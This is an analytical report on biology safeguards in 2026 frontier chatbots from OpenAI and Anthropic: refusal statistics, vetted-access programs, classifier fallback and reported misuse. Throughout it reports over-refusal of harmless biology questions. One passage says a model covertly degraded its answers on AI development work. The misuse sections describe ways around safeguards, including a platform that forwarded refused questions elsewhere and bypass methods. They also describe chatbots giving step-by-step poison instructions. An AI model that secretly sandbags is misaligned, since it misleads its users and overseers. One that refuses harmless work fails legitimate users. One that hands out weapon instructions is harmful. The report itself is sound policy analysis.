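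According to the GPT-6 Astra system card, OpenAI trained the model to withhold high-risk dual-use procedures that are common on the path to a biological weapon, along with dual-use research on dangerous agents. The monitors also restrict help that would make certain laboratory work easier, such as advice on better ways to produce or alter a toxin, or on scaling up a restricted process. This description is narrower than the 2025 one, which named whole fields such as immunology. It suggests that OpenAI now considers the danger of the material as well as the level of detail, so a student whose harmless laboratory yeast will not grow should have less trouble getting help than one working with flu.

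In OpenAI's own tests, run without the monitors, Astra responded safely to 99.8% of the most dangerous biology requests and 97.0% of the dual-use ones, compared with 94.3% and 91.1% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. But it also refused 2.2% of harmless biology requests, up from 1.1%. OpenAI reports that across all subjects Astra is both safer and less likely to refuse harmless requests, so the rise in biology refusals appears to be an exception.

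SecureBio found the same pattern when it tested Astra with safeguards on. Astra refused 82.9% of harmful requests, up from 66.2%, and allowed 95.3% of harmless ones, down from 99%. According to SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*, the best systems refuse more than 90% of high-risk requests on this test, so Astra appears to be behind. SecureBio's figure for harmful requests is much lower than OpenAI's, probably because the two used different questions and standards. SecureBio counts refusals, whereas OpenAI counts any answer it considers safe.

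### The access programs

Scientists who need biology details that OpenAI's models withhold can ask the company to vet their institution. The first such scheme, the Life Science Research Special Access Program of 2025, was for select institutions that already had service agreements with OpenAI. They applied through their account representative, and OpenAI considered their biosafety controls, security controls and planned work.

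In 2026 OpenAI offered scientists two main access routes. Trusted Access for Biology Research loosens the limits on the company's main models, including GPT-6 Astra. GPT-Rosalind is a separate family of models built for the life sciences and named after the DNA researcher Rosalind Franklin. OpenAI launched it in April and released new versions in June and October.

| Program | Who can apply | What it provides |
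|---|---|---|
| Special Access Program | Select institutions with a service agreement | More detailed dual-use answers |
| Trusted Access for Biology Research | Organizations doing biological or life sciences work | Higher-risk dual-use answers from the main models |
| Rosalind Discovery | Organizations with an Enterprise or Business agreement | A Rosalind 5.5 model for everyday work, such as analyzing data and planning experiments |
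| Rosalind Research | The same organizations, after a stricter review | More capable models for frontier biology, including GPT-6 Rosalind for a limited set of organizations |
| Rosalind Academic Plan | Laboratories at US universities | Rosalind in ChatGPT and in Codex, OpenAI's coding tool |
| Rosalind Biodefense | Vetted developers of defensive tools | Rosalind at OpenAI's expense |

GPT-Rosalind is more capable in biology as well as less restricted. OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-5.5*, the system card for the June version, reports that the model outperformed the regular GPT-5.5 in beneficial biology and was about equal elsewhere. For the April launch, the gene therapy company Dyno Therapeutics supplied unpublished RNA sequences, and OpenAI compared the model with 57 past scores from human experts. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Rosalind for life sciences research* (2026) reports that the best of ten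 attempts by the model beat about 95% of the experts at predicting how a sequence would function and about 84% at designing new ones. A scientist who asked only once would probably see weaker results.

OpenAI's checks focus on the institution. Its *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* requires applicants to prove their identity, affiliation and authority to apply, and to describe research that fits the institution's mission. Approved uses include vaccine development, clinical work and supervised scientific education. OpenAI also asks about channels for reporting misconduct, controls against insider misuse and a named person who oversees access. An approved organization must tell OpenAI within 24 hours if it suspects misuse. It must also generally cover OpenAI's costs if someone uses its access in breach of the terms and a third party wins a claim. For the Rosalind preview, OpenAI's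 *Request access* also required a government ID check.

Under these terms, a user's purpose matters again, because the institution vouches for its researchers and has a financial reason to supervise them. As under the Special Access Program, OpenAI still monitors their conversations and blocks the most dangerous content.

GPT-Rosalind has two tiers, Discovery and Research, which reflect different degrees of trust. OpenAI's customer guide, *GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research*, says that Discovery covers work such as reviewing literature, writing scientific code and interpreting protocols, and has stricter monitoring than Research. An organization approved for Discovery must pass another review to move up. Much of the work listed under Discovery looks fairly routine, yet OpenAI restricts even this tier to vetted organizations, which suggests that it is cautious about the model's abilities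 as well as about particular answers.

*OpenAI launches Rosalind Biodefense, offers federal agencies early access* (Buntz, 2026) reported on the biodefense program in May. The program pays for access by developers building defenses against pandemics and biological attacks. Early partners include Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory and the vaccine initiative CEPI, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI is giving away its life sciences AI model*. Fourth Eon and SecureDNA use the model for DNA screening. Academic, nonprofit and government-affiliated teams can apply, as can small and medium-sized ones with a clear public benefit. The program may therefore reach some groups that do defensive work but could not afford the commercial version.

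### Who is left out

OpenAI's biology access programs accept only organizations, while its equivalent program for cybersecurity lets individual practitioners verify their identity and request access. One possible reason is that security researchers can do serious work alone with a laptop, while most experimental biologists need a laboratory, which usually belongs to an institution. This reason applies less well to independent computational biologists, who may not need a laboratory.

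Using GPT-Rosalind requires OpenAI's approval, so a paid ChatGPT subscription or a university email address is not enough. OpenAI does not extend one laboratory's approval to the rest of its university. Students cannot apply themselves, but they can benefit if their institution joins and supervises their work. Approved organizations may use Rosalind only internally, so under the ordinary terms a start-up could not build it into a product for hospitals or other laboratories.

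Access to GPT-Rosalind depends less on location than it did at first. OpenAI initially offered it only to business customers in the United States. IT Brief New Zealand's *OpenAI updates GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research* (2026) reported that OpenAI opened the preview to eligible organizations worldwide in June 2026. The preview ended in September. The academic plan is still limited to US universities, so a small laboratory in Brazil or Kenya would need either to apply through an institution with a commercial agreement or to have a defensive project that qualifies for the biodefense program.

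### Is detail the right dividing line?

A limit on detail doesn't affect most teaching and general medicine. A class can learn how viruses spread and how vaccines work, and a nurse can ask why an antibiotic has failed, without needing instructions for growing viruses or bacteria. A filter that blocks whole topics can stop all of these questions. OpenAI's rule also gives the public a substantive answer instead of an outright refusal.

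Working scientists get much less from high-level answers. A virologist already knows generally how flu vaccines work and is more likely to want to know why a particular batch failed. High-level answers can help experts outside their own specialty, but within it they are often asking for the very detail the rule leaves out, so some of the people with the best reasons for asking get the least help.

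OpenAI acknowledges the friction this causes and says it puts safety first in dual-use cases. Its remedy is to vet institutions while keeping the public rule strict. In the Astra card, it argues that this vetting lets it support advanced research without relying only on broad restrictions. The approach suits a company such as Moderna, an early Rosalind customer that can be expected to have lawyers, security staff and administrative staff, but it works less well for a three-person laboratory with equally good intentions. The checks measure how well an organization governs itself, which probably depends more on its size than on the value of its research.

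The rule may also become less useful as models improve, because an expert may need only the idea, not the practical steps. OpenAI lists finding creative ideas, producing novel designs and getting practical help among the main obstacles for experts pursuing a new threat. Astra scored below the Critical threshold on all four current design tests, and OpenAI is considering further safeguards for later models that might cross it.

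## Anthropic's biology filters on Claude Fable 5

OpenAI lets its main models discuss most of biology with the public but withholds practical detail. Anthropic instead restricted Claude Fable 5 by subject. When it released the model in June 2026, it sent nearly all biology questions to an older one. It narrowed this restriction two months later and then began giving vetted scientists access to a version with looser limits, but most professional biology questions put to Fable still go to a weaker model.

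### A narrow filter in 2025 and a broad one in 2026

According to IntuitionLabs, a consultancy that serves the drug industry, Anthropic first used its stricter AI Safety Level 3 safeguards in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4. Anthropic had not established that Opus 4 was dangerous enough to need them, but it could no longer rule this out. The safeguards narrowly targeted requests for help making or obtaining chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic was most concerned about a long series of answers that could guide someone through a whole project. The safeguards would rarely have affected a student asking about cell biology.

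Fable 5 was a much more capable model. Earlier in 2026, Anthropic had considered its first Mythos model too disruptive for any existing safeguards and given it to only a handful of organizations. Less than three months later, it released Fable 5, a model of the same class, to the public, as Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reported.

According to Anthropic, Fable 5 could outperform experts on some highly complex biological tasks and give operational support on others. The company also cited the 2026 threat assessment, in which US intelligence agencies noted that several states probably maintain active offensive biological and chemical weapons programs, and argued that access to a frontier model could speed up such programs. State programs are harder to guard against than novices because their trained staff can pass for ordinary researchers, but a filter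 that blocks the whole subject does not have to distinguish weapons staff from ordinary researchers.

### What users ran into

At launch, classifiers checked each prompt before it reached Fable 5. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, says that Anthropic's own apps automatically sent flagged prompts to Claude Opus 4.8 instead.

The filter caught basic biology questions as well as research questions. According to the technology news site Silicon Canals, reporters at The Verge and Business Insider got answers from Opus 4.8 instead of Fable 5 when they asked what mitochondria are (the parts of a cell that supply its energy), or asked about mRNA vaccines, the basic mechanisms of cancer, or prions (misfolded proteins that cause brain disease). A researcher at the Institute for Disease Modeling, part of the Gates Foundation, complained that the filter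 was triggered on practically the first turn of new sessions in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool.

Switching models for the mitochondria question did little damage, since Opus 4.8 can explain mitochondria well. The disease modeler's complaint is more serious. Epidemiologists write a lot of code, and the code for an epidemic model is full of words such as "infection" and "transmission". Anthropic's help page *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models* explains that the checks cover everything the model reads, including files, web search results and its memory of earlier conversations. If they did so at launch, a folder of epidemic code could have set off the filter before the researcher asked anything about biology.

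Anthropic's marketing probably made the reaction worse. The company had promoted Fable 5 as far ahead of its rivals in drug discovery and scientific research, according to pharmaphorum's *Anthropic puts life sciences at heart of new AI model*. Biologists and chemists then found that the public version passed their questions to an older model.

The angriest response was to a separate restriction on AI development. Fortune (2026) reported that Fable would weaken its answers when it detected advanced AI development work, without users being able to tell. The biology filter redirected people openly, and Anthropic's help page now lists AI development among the subjects that trigger a visible switch to another model. Openness is useful in medicine too, because a nurse who sees that a weaker model has answered can check the answer elsewhere, but may act on a degraded answer if the change is hidden.

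Fable's safeguards could also be bypassed. HLTH (2026), a health-industry news and events company, reported that an Amazon research report had described ways to do so, and that the resulting concerns led to a suspension of access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 under US export controls. The government lifted the controls on June 30, after Anthropic had worked with Amazon and US authorities on changes that included a better safety classifier. A broad filter can block a schoolchild's question about cells and still miss a well-disguised dangerous request.

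### The argument for blocking first

Anthropic says it knew the launch filter would frustrate people with legitimate biology questions. It chose the filter because waiting for much better safeguards would have delayed Fable 5 for everyone by "weeks or months".

This argument is strong for most users. If Anthropic had delayed the release, biologists would have kept using Opus 4.8, which they got anyway, while programmers and accountants would have waited for a filter that seldom affected them. The argument is weaker for people like the disease modeler, who lost some of the benefit of a prompt release because their programming set off the biology filter.

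It also takes the state of the filter in June as given. Exceptions are difficult to add because attackers can imitate whatever the filter allows. If it lets through homework questions, people will present other questions as homework. Anthropic therefore has to test each exception against jailbreaks as well as honest users, and it says this takes further research. That explains some delay, but perhaps not a launch at which almost every exception was missing. Anthropic had been working with Mythos-class models for months, and recognizing a question about mitochondria as harmless does not sound like a difficult research problem.

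### How Anthropic rewrote the filter

Anthropic introduced the new classifier on August 6, 2026 in its own apps and on its developer platform, with other companies' cloud services to follow. Anthropic says it worked on the classifier for several weeks, starting with its "constitution", the written rules that separate permitted from restricted content. The company rewrote these rules to describe harmless uses in detail. In an invented example, a patient asks whether a positive hepatitis test means they can infect their family. A rule that simply restricts virology gives little guidance on this question, but explicitly permitting the interpretation of test results makes clear that it is allowed.

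Anthropic then asked a range of experts inside and outside the company to comment on the changes. People who work in a field are more likely than outsiders to notice that an alarming-sounding phrase is routine in a clinic, or that a harmless-looking exception covers something dangerous.

Anthropic then produced new training data based on the revised constitution and retrained the classifier on it. Finally, the company checked that the new version still generally triggered on harmful content and dual-use research while allowing more of the harmless uses.

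Anthropic explains the result with a diagram that arranges requests from clearly harmless to clearly harmful. Dual-use requests come just before the harmful ones, and the filter is meant to block both. It also blocks a safety margin of probably innocent requests on the harmless side of the dual-use ones. In June the margin included most ordinary biology. In August Anthropic moved the boundary toward the dual-use requests, which made the margin much smaller.

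Anthropic moved the boundary and says the classifier also became better at telling harmless requests from dual-use ones. Moving the boundary alone would let more dangerous requests through. The update probably did some of both, but outsiders can't know how much of each unless Anthropic publishes more about missed requests.

### What the 85% figure covers

In Anthropic's testing, the update reduced biology-related fallbacks, in which Fable switches to another model, by about 85% across the company's products.

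Anthropic has described the 85% reduction in two ways. The August announcement applies it to biology-related fallbacks in general. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*, published in September, says the safeguards fire 85% less often for "benign requests related to elementary biology and medical questions". Both can be roughly true if simple questions made up most of the blocked traffic, which seems likely for a product with so many ordinary users. But the second description doesn't cover professional researchers, so a virologist should not expect 85% fewer interruptions.

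If the June filter really redirected almost every biology question to the weaker model, an 85% cut would still leave about one in seven redirected, assuming people kept asking the same mix of questions. Many would be dual-use requests that Anthropic means to block, but some would be harmless, and the company says that false positives will inevitably remain.

Patients and students gained the most, as Anthropic expects far fewer fallbacks when people ask Fable to interpret lab results, explain symptoms or teach them biology. Anthropic also says healthcare professionals can get more help with clinical tasks. The filter still covers virology, toxicology, molecular design and drug development, and Anthropic says Fable is not yet usable for professional work in these areas.

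Some ordinary medical questions fall on both sides of this division. An emergency doctor who asks how a drug overdose affects the heart is doing clinical work, which Anthropic wants to allow, but is also asking about toxicology, which it restricts. The rewritten rules presumably cover the common cases, but a classifier will sometimes misclassify such questions, and the doctor may have little time to rephrase.

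The announcement does not state what share of dangerous requests the classifier missed before the change or misses now. It says only that the new classifier still "generally" triggers on the content it should block. A detailed account of where the filter fails would help attackers, but a single overall rate would reveal much less. Without that rate, the public knows how much more convenient the filter has become but cannot tell how much protection, if any, Anthropic gave up.

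### How a fallback works

When the biology classifier flags a request in one of Anthropic's apps, the system reruns it on an Opus model in the same conversation. By August, Opus 5 had replaced Opus 4.8 for biology requests. The user sees a notice about the switch, and a label shows which model wrote the answer. The conversation stays on Opus until the user changes it back.

Switching back to Fable 5 does not always work, because the original question is still in the conversation and can set off the filter again. The help page suggests editing that message first. Users can also turn off automatic switching. A blocked request then pauses the conversation, and the user chooses whether to rewrite it or send it to a weaker model.

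Opus 5 has its own safeguards, which can block a request that Fable's filter has redirected to it. For example, a student might ask why a flu strain grows poorly and then ask for help with a failed batch. The first question may count as education, in which case Fable would answer it. The second is laboratory virology, so it would probably go to Opus 5, whose safeguards might block it too. If they don't, the student could get practical help from the weaker model that OpenAI's default rule would withhold. OpenAI's rule limits how specific an answer can be, whereas Anthropic's system limits how capable a model the student can consult.

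Companies that build products on Fable through Anthropic's API have to set up the fallback themselves. Until they do, a blocked request returns a message that is marked as successful but includes a reason for stopping. If a health app's developers overlooked this, a patient might get an empty reply to a question that Anthropic's own app would have passed to Opus.

The arrangement also complicated independent testing. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* points out that Claude Code recorded the switch in a separate log entry instead of in the answer. Testers had to search the logs to find out which model had done a task, and anyone who did not could have attributed Opus's work, including its mistakes, to Fable.

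Anthropic charges for biology requests that the filter blocks before Fable has written anything, but not for cybersecurity requests blocked at the same point. It says the charge is meant to disrupt coordinated attacks on the safeguards. Because the switch is visible, an attacker can see at once whether a wording got through, and could send thousands of variations to learn where the boundary lies. The charge adds only a little to the cost of doing this. At Fable 5.2's price of $8 per million input tokens (the small pieces of text a model reads), ten thousand probes of 500 tokens each would cost $40 if Anthropic bills them at the usual rate. The charge is therefore likely to deter only very large automated attacks, and account monitoring probably does more against a patient individual.

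As of September 2026, Anthropic justifies charging for blocked biology requests partly by saying that its false positive rates are lowest in biology and the other categories it bills for. A low false positive rate means that the filter blocks only a small share of harmless requests, but most people charged for a blocked request could still have asked for something harmless.

### Why most blocked requests are innocent

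Dangerous requests have a very low *base rate*, meaning they make up a tiny share of the total. Suppose people send Fable a million biology requests and 20 of them, or one in 50,000, are dangerous. The table compares three imaginary filters. The second blocks 85% fewer harmless requests than the first, to match Anthropic's reported improvement. Every other number is invented.

| Filter | Dangerous requests caught, out of 20 | Harmless requests blocked | Dangerous share of everything blocked |
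|---|---|---|---|
| Very broad | 20 | 800,000 | 1 in 40,000 |
| Narrower | 19 | 120,000 | About 1 in 6,300 |
| Extremely precise | 19 | 1,000 | About 1 in 54 |

The narrower filter spares 680,000 people an unnecessary switch, but more than 99.9% of the requests it blocks are still harmless. Even with the extremely precise filter, which blocks only one in a thousand harmless requests, about 98% of blocked requests are harmless.

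The general rule is short. Let *p* be the share of requests that are dangerous, *s* the share of dangerous requests that the filter catches, and *f* the share of harmless requests that it blocks. The dangerous share of everything blocked is then

*ps* / (*ps* + (1 − *p*)*f*).

When *p* is very small, this equals one half only if *f* is about equal to *ps*. In the example, for half of its alarms to be correct, a filter that catches 19 of the 20 dangerous requests could block only about 19 harmless ones in the million. Realistic improvements in classifying short pieces of text are unlikely to achieve that.

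A filter that is nearly always wrong when it fires can still be worth having if it prevents more harm than it causes. Fallback keeps the harm from mistakes low for most people. A person asking about cholesterol loses very little by getting an answer from Opus 5, so Anthropic can accept a great many such mistakes to stop one serious attempt. The harm is much greater for a scientist whose whole project depends on what the stronger model can do.

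The example also shows why the missing figure matters. The narrower filter lets through one more dangerous request than the broad one, but users would see the same 85% improvement if it let through five more, or none. Whether the trade was good depends on the numbers in the first column, and Anthropic has published only a change in the second.

### What biologists were missing

The filter kept professionals from doing the kind of protein design that Anthropic has demonstrated in its own research. In September the company reported that Mythos 5.1 had designed proteins that bind to 12 chosen targets, a common first step toward a new drug. Two outside organizations tested the designs in the laboratory, and nearly half worked, compared with a typical 10% to 15% in the field. On three of the targets, the proteins bound ten times more tightly than the best designs submitted to a series of public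 competitions, although for one of the three Anthropic compared only designs aimed at the same part of the target.

That target was a protein from Nipah virus, a bat-borne virus that kills many of the people it infects. A protein that sticks to the virus could lead to a treatment. The work combines virology with molecular design, two of the subjects Fable redirects to Opus, so an outside scientist using the public model would have had trouble repeating it. In *Claude accelerates protein design*, an earlier account of its protein work, Anthropic acknowledged using both Mythos and Opus models at a time when its most capable model blocked life science research tasks.

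The restriction was in tension with Anthropic's efforts to attract scientists. In the summer of 2026, Anthropic offered 10,000 free or discounted subscriptions to researchers at academic and nonprofit institutions, and credits of up to $50,000 for individual projects. The credit program had until then mostly supported work in the biological sciences. Researchers in biology and chemistry could use only the Opus models for their professional questions, while a physicist with the same subscription could use Fable.

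Opus is still a strong model, and it is good enough for many tasks in a biology laboratory, such as drafting a grant application or tidying a spreadsheet. Losing access to Fable 5 matters for the difficult work, where Anthropic itself claims the greatest benefits for medicine.

### The Life Sciences Verification Program

Anthropic's remedy is trusted access through the Life Sciences Verification Program, which it announced with Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 on September 1, 2026. By then, it had already enrolled the first participants in partnership with the US government. Members use Mythos with a filter designed for professional research and development. Anthropic has no separate biology model like OpenAI's GPT-Rosalind.

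The program relaxes only the biology safeguards. A drug company that joins it still cannot use Mythos to write hacking tools, for example, and security teams have to apply separately to the Cyber Verification Program. Anthropic's description of the life sciences program also includes its less capable models, Opus and Sonnet. This should help laboratories that set off the filters on Opus and do not need the most powerful model.

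Access was limited at first. In early September, IntuitionLabs described the program as open by invitation only, and Anthropic said that Mythos 5.1 was available only to a set of US organizations. The company was coordinating with the US government to add more US and foreign organizations. The government had been involved since at least the June export controls, after which Anthropic restored Mythos 5 to a group of US organizations with official approval. Government involvement may help identify foreign weapons programs, about which a company knows little. But a vaccine laboratory in another country may have to wait for decisions from both the US government and Anthropic.

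Vetting probably makes dangerous requests rarer. Suppose they are ten times rarer among approved scientists than among the public, at 2 in a million instead of 20. The same filter would then block almost as many harmless requests but only a tenth as many dangerous ones, and each mistake would interrupt serious research. This is a good argument for a looser filter. But approved scientists can also use the stronger model, so a dishonest insider or someone with a stolen password could get more help than anyone using Fable, and could do more harm.

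Anthropic relies on monitoring to limit this danger. By default, it keeps prompts and answers from Mythos and Fable for 30 days so that it can check them for misuse. A drug company's records may include unpublished molecules and trial results that it would rather not leave with a supplier.

The Enterprise Frontier Safeguards system is meant to resolve this conflict. The customer stores the data on cloud servers it controls, and Anthropic's automated checks run there. If a suspicious conversation needs human review, the customer's own staff do it by default. Anthropic planned to introduce the system in phases from the fall of 2026. It protects trade secrets well, but it also means that the first people to review possible misuse work for the organization where it may have happened. A careful company with a good security department will manage this, but in a small laboratory the reviewer could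 be a close colleague of the person under review.

Until the new system is ready, eligible cybersecurity customers whose existing agreements bar Anthropic from retaining their data can keep those terms for Mythos 5.2. Anthropic makes no such offer to life scientists on its page for the model, so those who join now can expect the company to keep their conversations for the full 30 days.

### Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2

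In November 2026 Anthropic replaced both models with Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 but kept the same basic arrangement. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* says the public model still sends flagged biology questions to Opus 5, and the help page still advises against using Fable for professional biology or drug development. The main change for scientists is that life sciences researchers can now apply for Mythos through the verification program. Mythos 5.2 has looser safeguards and costs the same as Fable 5.2.

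On Terminal-Bench-Science, a broad test of scientific work, Fable 5.2 scored 74.6% and Mythos 5.2 scored 75.3%. Anthropic attributes the gap to tasks in which Fable's safeguards intervened. The 0.7-point difference suggests that the filters lower performance only slightly across science as a whole, but because this is an average, the drop could still be large in the few areas they cover. In protein design, where the filters apply, Anthropic reports a score for Mythos but not for Fable.

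The protein design results raise another problem for fallback. Mythos 5.2 scored 85.1%, and Mythos 5.1 had scored 79.1%. Opus 5.5, a cheaper model that Anthropic released to the public in September, scored 82.6% when Anthropic tested it without safeguards. On this measure, at least, Opus 5.5 did better than Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic was then reserving for vetted scientists.

Fallback protects people only while the substitute is clearly less capable in biology than the model it replaces. That may be why Fable 5.2 falls back to the older Opus 5 and not to Opus 5.5, although Anthropic has not given this as its reason. As the cheaper models improve, that gap narrows, so Anthropic will have to keep an old model for biology questions or put stricter filters on the new ones. Opus 5.5 already has its own safeguards that can switch a conversation to another model.

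## Suspected biological misuse in real use of chatbots

Most of the public evidence about real attempts to misuse chatbots for biology comes from journalists and a few arrests. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes five cases in which scientists used Claude for research that could support biological weapons. As far as Anthropic knew, no private company had published such evidence before.

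### Five cases at Anthropic

The users appeared to be working scientists who had evaded the rules against using Claude in certain countries. Several appeared to have state funding or ties to state institutions. Anthropic did not name the countries or institutions. It said that it was not claiming the scientists intended harm, and that identifying them could put them in danger.

| Research | What concerned Anthropic | What its filter did |
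|---|---|---|
| Funding application for work on making chikungunya, a mosquito-borne virus, spread more easily and evade immunity | Apparently civilian researchers planned to do the work at a military institute | Blocked the requests |
| Study of how bird flu adapts to mammals | The plans could have produced a strain with greater pandemic potential | Confined the work to Anthropic's weakest models |
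| Funding application on how orthopoxviruses, the smallpox family, disable immune defenses | The findings could help someone weaken a virus or strengthen one | Allowed it |
| A catalog of venom components and a system for improving them | The work aimed at painkillers but could also yield paralyzing agents | Largely allowed it |
| Computer redesign of several toxins | The researcher told Claude to keep the toxins' identities vague in progress reports | Largely allowed it |

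Anthropic became suspicious of the users in these cases because they were hiding who they were and their research could make a pathogen or toxin more dangerous, although none of them asked for a weapon. In the chikungunya case, the mention of a military institute led the company to investigate even though its filter had blocked every request. Anthropic found a platform that served dozens of life scientists, many of them virologists, and disguised their location. The platform's developer had also arranged for a competitor's model to receive the questions that Claude refused.

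The public heard about these cases through headlines like Fox Business' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to use AI for biological weapons*, but "blocked" describes only some of what happened. In three of the five cases, the filter let most or all of the work through. Anthropic banned the users in both toxin cases for breaking its regional rules, so it did not have to show that they had misused biology.

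In the chikungunya case, Anthropic closed the accounts in May 2026, worked with partners to take down the networks behind them, and shared its findings with government authorities and the AI companies affected. The platform's operator was back within days. The research also continued, and Claude helped edit documents about it that stressed the functions the altered virus had lost rather than those it had gained.

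In the bird flu case, Anthropic judged that Claude had given limited, mostly clerical help over several weeks and thousands of messages. Opus 5, a stronger model, drafted the entire orthopoxvirus application in about an hour, including the central hypothesis and the experimental design. None of the five cases involved Fable or Mythos, so they do not test the much broader filter that Anthropic put on Fable. That filter covers virology and would probably have caught the orthopoxvirus application, but it now sends such requests to the same model, Opus 5.

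### What Anthropic did not establish

Anthropic took the cases as a sign that state-linked scientists doing dual-use research routinely get around its controls. It did not show that any of this work belonged to a weapons program, and it did not conclude that Claude was helping anyone toward an imminent biological attack.

Outside experts were more cautious. Gounder (2026), in *Anthropic report*, quotes Gregory Koblentz, a biodefense scholar at George Mason University, who says nobody can tell from these cases whether or how the research was related to a weapons program. The pathogens already circulate in parts of the world and threaten public health, so scientists have ordinary reasons to study them. Military institutes, including American ones, study infections to protect their troops. To judge a project, Koblentz would want to know about the researcher's publications, the institution's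 funding and whether the country has an active weapons program.

Koblentz accepts that evading the controls could indicate a wish for secrecy, but says it could also mean that scientists wanted the best tools for their careers. This is a serious objection, because Anthropic's own rules partly cause the behavior that made it suspicious. A cancer researcher in a blocked country has to hide to use Claude, much as a weapons scientist would. The request to keep the toxins' identities vague is harder to explain as innocent, although a researcher might also want to keep unpublished work from a foreign company.

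Anthropic also searched 30 days of activity associated with what it calls adversarial state institutions, and found about 35 separate research efforts. Most were ordinary civilian science, but some had notable dual-use potential. Anthropic did not say how many had this potential, or whether the competitor's model had answered the questions Claude refused.

### State scientists and lone novices

In the 2026 threat assessment that Anthropic cited to justify Fable 5's filter, US intelligence agencies also judged that some states with offensive chemical and biological weapons programs will probably keep investing in them. They think China, North Korea and Russia probably have the knowledge and ability to produce and use traditional pathogens and toxins. They also warn that advances in fields such as synthetic biology and genome editing could lead to new biological threats. That warning does not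 mention chatbots, so it supports Anthropic's concern about who might want a chatbot's help but does not show that anyone has received it.

According to the agencies, most states with these programs have developed the weapons for tactical uses such as targeted killings. A toxin made to kill one dissident would violate the Biological Weapons Convention but might not meet the AI companies' harm thresholds, which concern catastrophes.

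A lone novice needs knowledge that specialists already have, and most likely has to ask about a known agent and how to make it. A filter can look for that content and block it with little inconvenience to most people, because few need practical instructions for a known weapon. Anthropic designed its earlier filters for this kind of user, and says that people who talk openly about harm are usually not very sophisticated.

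A state scientist already has training, colleagues, a laboratory and perhaps the pathogen itself. Such a person may ask Claude to analyze data, plan a study or write a funding application, as an honest scientist would. The work may produce a compound too new to be on any list. Anthropic allowed most of the toxin work for this reason, and concluded that a filter alone "cannot simultaneously enable benefit and prevent harm" in such areas. It thinks only vetted users should get the most advanced biological help, with records that let the company look for misuse later.

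Vetting is difficult when states are involved because a government can give its scientists real job titles and a real institution to vouch for them. The scientists themselves may not know what their work is for. Anthropic cites the Soviet weapons program Biopreparat, which employed thousands of researchers, most of whom believed they were doing basic or defensive science. Interviewing one of them might have revealed nothing suspicious. Vetting therefore has to consider the institution and the government behind it, which will shut out many harmless scientists in the countries concerned.

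### The New York Times transcripts

The cases at Anthropic show what some users wanted but reveal little about the most dangerous answers a chatbot will give. The New York Times reported on such answers in April 2026, in an article that The Star republished as *AI bots told scientists how to make biological weapons* (2026). Biosecurity experts, some of whom had tested models for AI companies, gave the Times more than a dozen conversations with leading chatbots. Together, the answers covered obtaining genetic material, turning it into a weapon and releasing it in public places. The Times withheld the most sensitive details.

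David Relman, a Stanford microbiologist, tested an unreleased chatbot for its developer. He said it answered questions he had not thought to ask and described how to release a pathogen to cause the most casualties. The developer later added some protections, but Relman considered them insufficient. Kevin Esvelt, a genetic engineer at MIT, supplied conversations with ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Claude. He wants companies to restrict a wider range of biological information and share it only with approved users.

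OpenAI, Google and Anthropic replied that the conversations did not contain enough detail to let someone cause harm. Google said its biologists had found the information in Gemini's answers to Esvelt publicly available and harmless, and that its newest models would no longer answer the more serious questions in the transcripts. Alexandra Sanderford of Anthropic said there was an "enormous difference" between plausible text and what a person would need to act.

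Part of this dispute is about whether the information was already public, and much of it probably was. But, as Anthropic itself argued in 2025, a chatbot can help in ways a website cannot. One scientist received about 8,000 words of instructions for making a virus that had once caused a pandemic. He said they contained errors but could still have helped someone considerably. Even if the separate facts were already public, putting them together may have helped.

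The New York Times showed the transcripts to seven experts in virology and biosecurity. Moritz Hanke of Johns Hopkins called some of the ideas for spreading infection "remarkably creative and realistic". Jens Kuhn, a bioweapons expert, thought the logistical advice could help skilled biologists, who often find it harder to turn a virus into a weapon than to make it. Gustavo Palacios, a virologist at Mount Sinai, doubted that an amateur could build a virus at all and was more worried about experienced people.

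The transcripts are limited as evidence because the people asking were experts, who knew what to ask for and how to recognize a good answer. A novice might lack that knowledge. The New York Times is also suing OpenAI over copyright, though the conversations came from outside scientists and involved three companies.

The newspaper also encountered an early form of fallback when it asked Claude about a microbe that attacks crops. The model refused and suggested an older version, which then discussed in detail the conditions in which the microbe would do the most damage. Sanderford said the switch was intentional because older models were less likely to provide harmful information.

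### Suspended accounts at OpenAI

In July 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that hundreds of people had asked ChatGPT how to make poisons or biological weapons since the previous summer. Some received step-by-step answers that OpenAI employees thought a high school biology student could follow, according to The Decoder's *Hundreds asked ChatGPT for poison and bioweapon recipes*. Executives had reportedly told staff that the models should not refuse too often, because frequent refusals would obstruct health researchers.

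OpenAI suspended the accounts but did not tell the authorities, and no US law required it to. CybersecAsia's *Investigative report reveals upgraded AI chatbot provided biological weapons instructions* (2026) notes that it is unclear whether the users meant harm or were testing the system. Outside experts who read the conversations called some of the answers "deadly accurate". An accurate answer shows that the safeguard failed, whoever was asking, but the hundreds of users were not necessarily planning attacks.

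Reporting every such user would give the police many names but few real suspects, and it would expose students and novelists to investigation. If developers report none, they rely on suspended users giving up instead of opening another account or using another chatbot. The AI Incident Reporting Act, a bill introduced in Congress in June 2026, would require developers of the most advanced models to report dangerous capabilities and safety incidents within seven days, but a suspicious question might not count as an incident.

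### What conversations can show

Records of real use can show that people seek this help, how they seek it and how a model responds, but not how much the model helped, because nobody knows what the same person would have achieved without it. Anthropic's judgment that its help with the bird flu research was limited is therefore an informed estimate, made without the comparison group a laboratory trial would have.

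Only the provider can normally read the conversations, and even it cannot see everything. Some of the scientists reached Claude through services that kept no record of what they wrote. When the chikungunya platform sent a refused question elsewhere, Anthropic could not see the answer. OODA Loop's *‘All it will take is one screw-up’* reports that Google DeepMind has its own team investigating suspicious activity. However, no outsider can combine what the companies see.

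Nobody knows how many cases the companies missed. Anthropic chose its five cases as notable examples, and people who hide well are less likely to appear in such a selection. A rise in reported cases could therefore mean more misuse or better detection.

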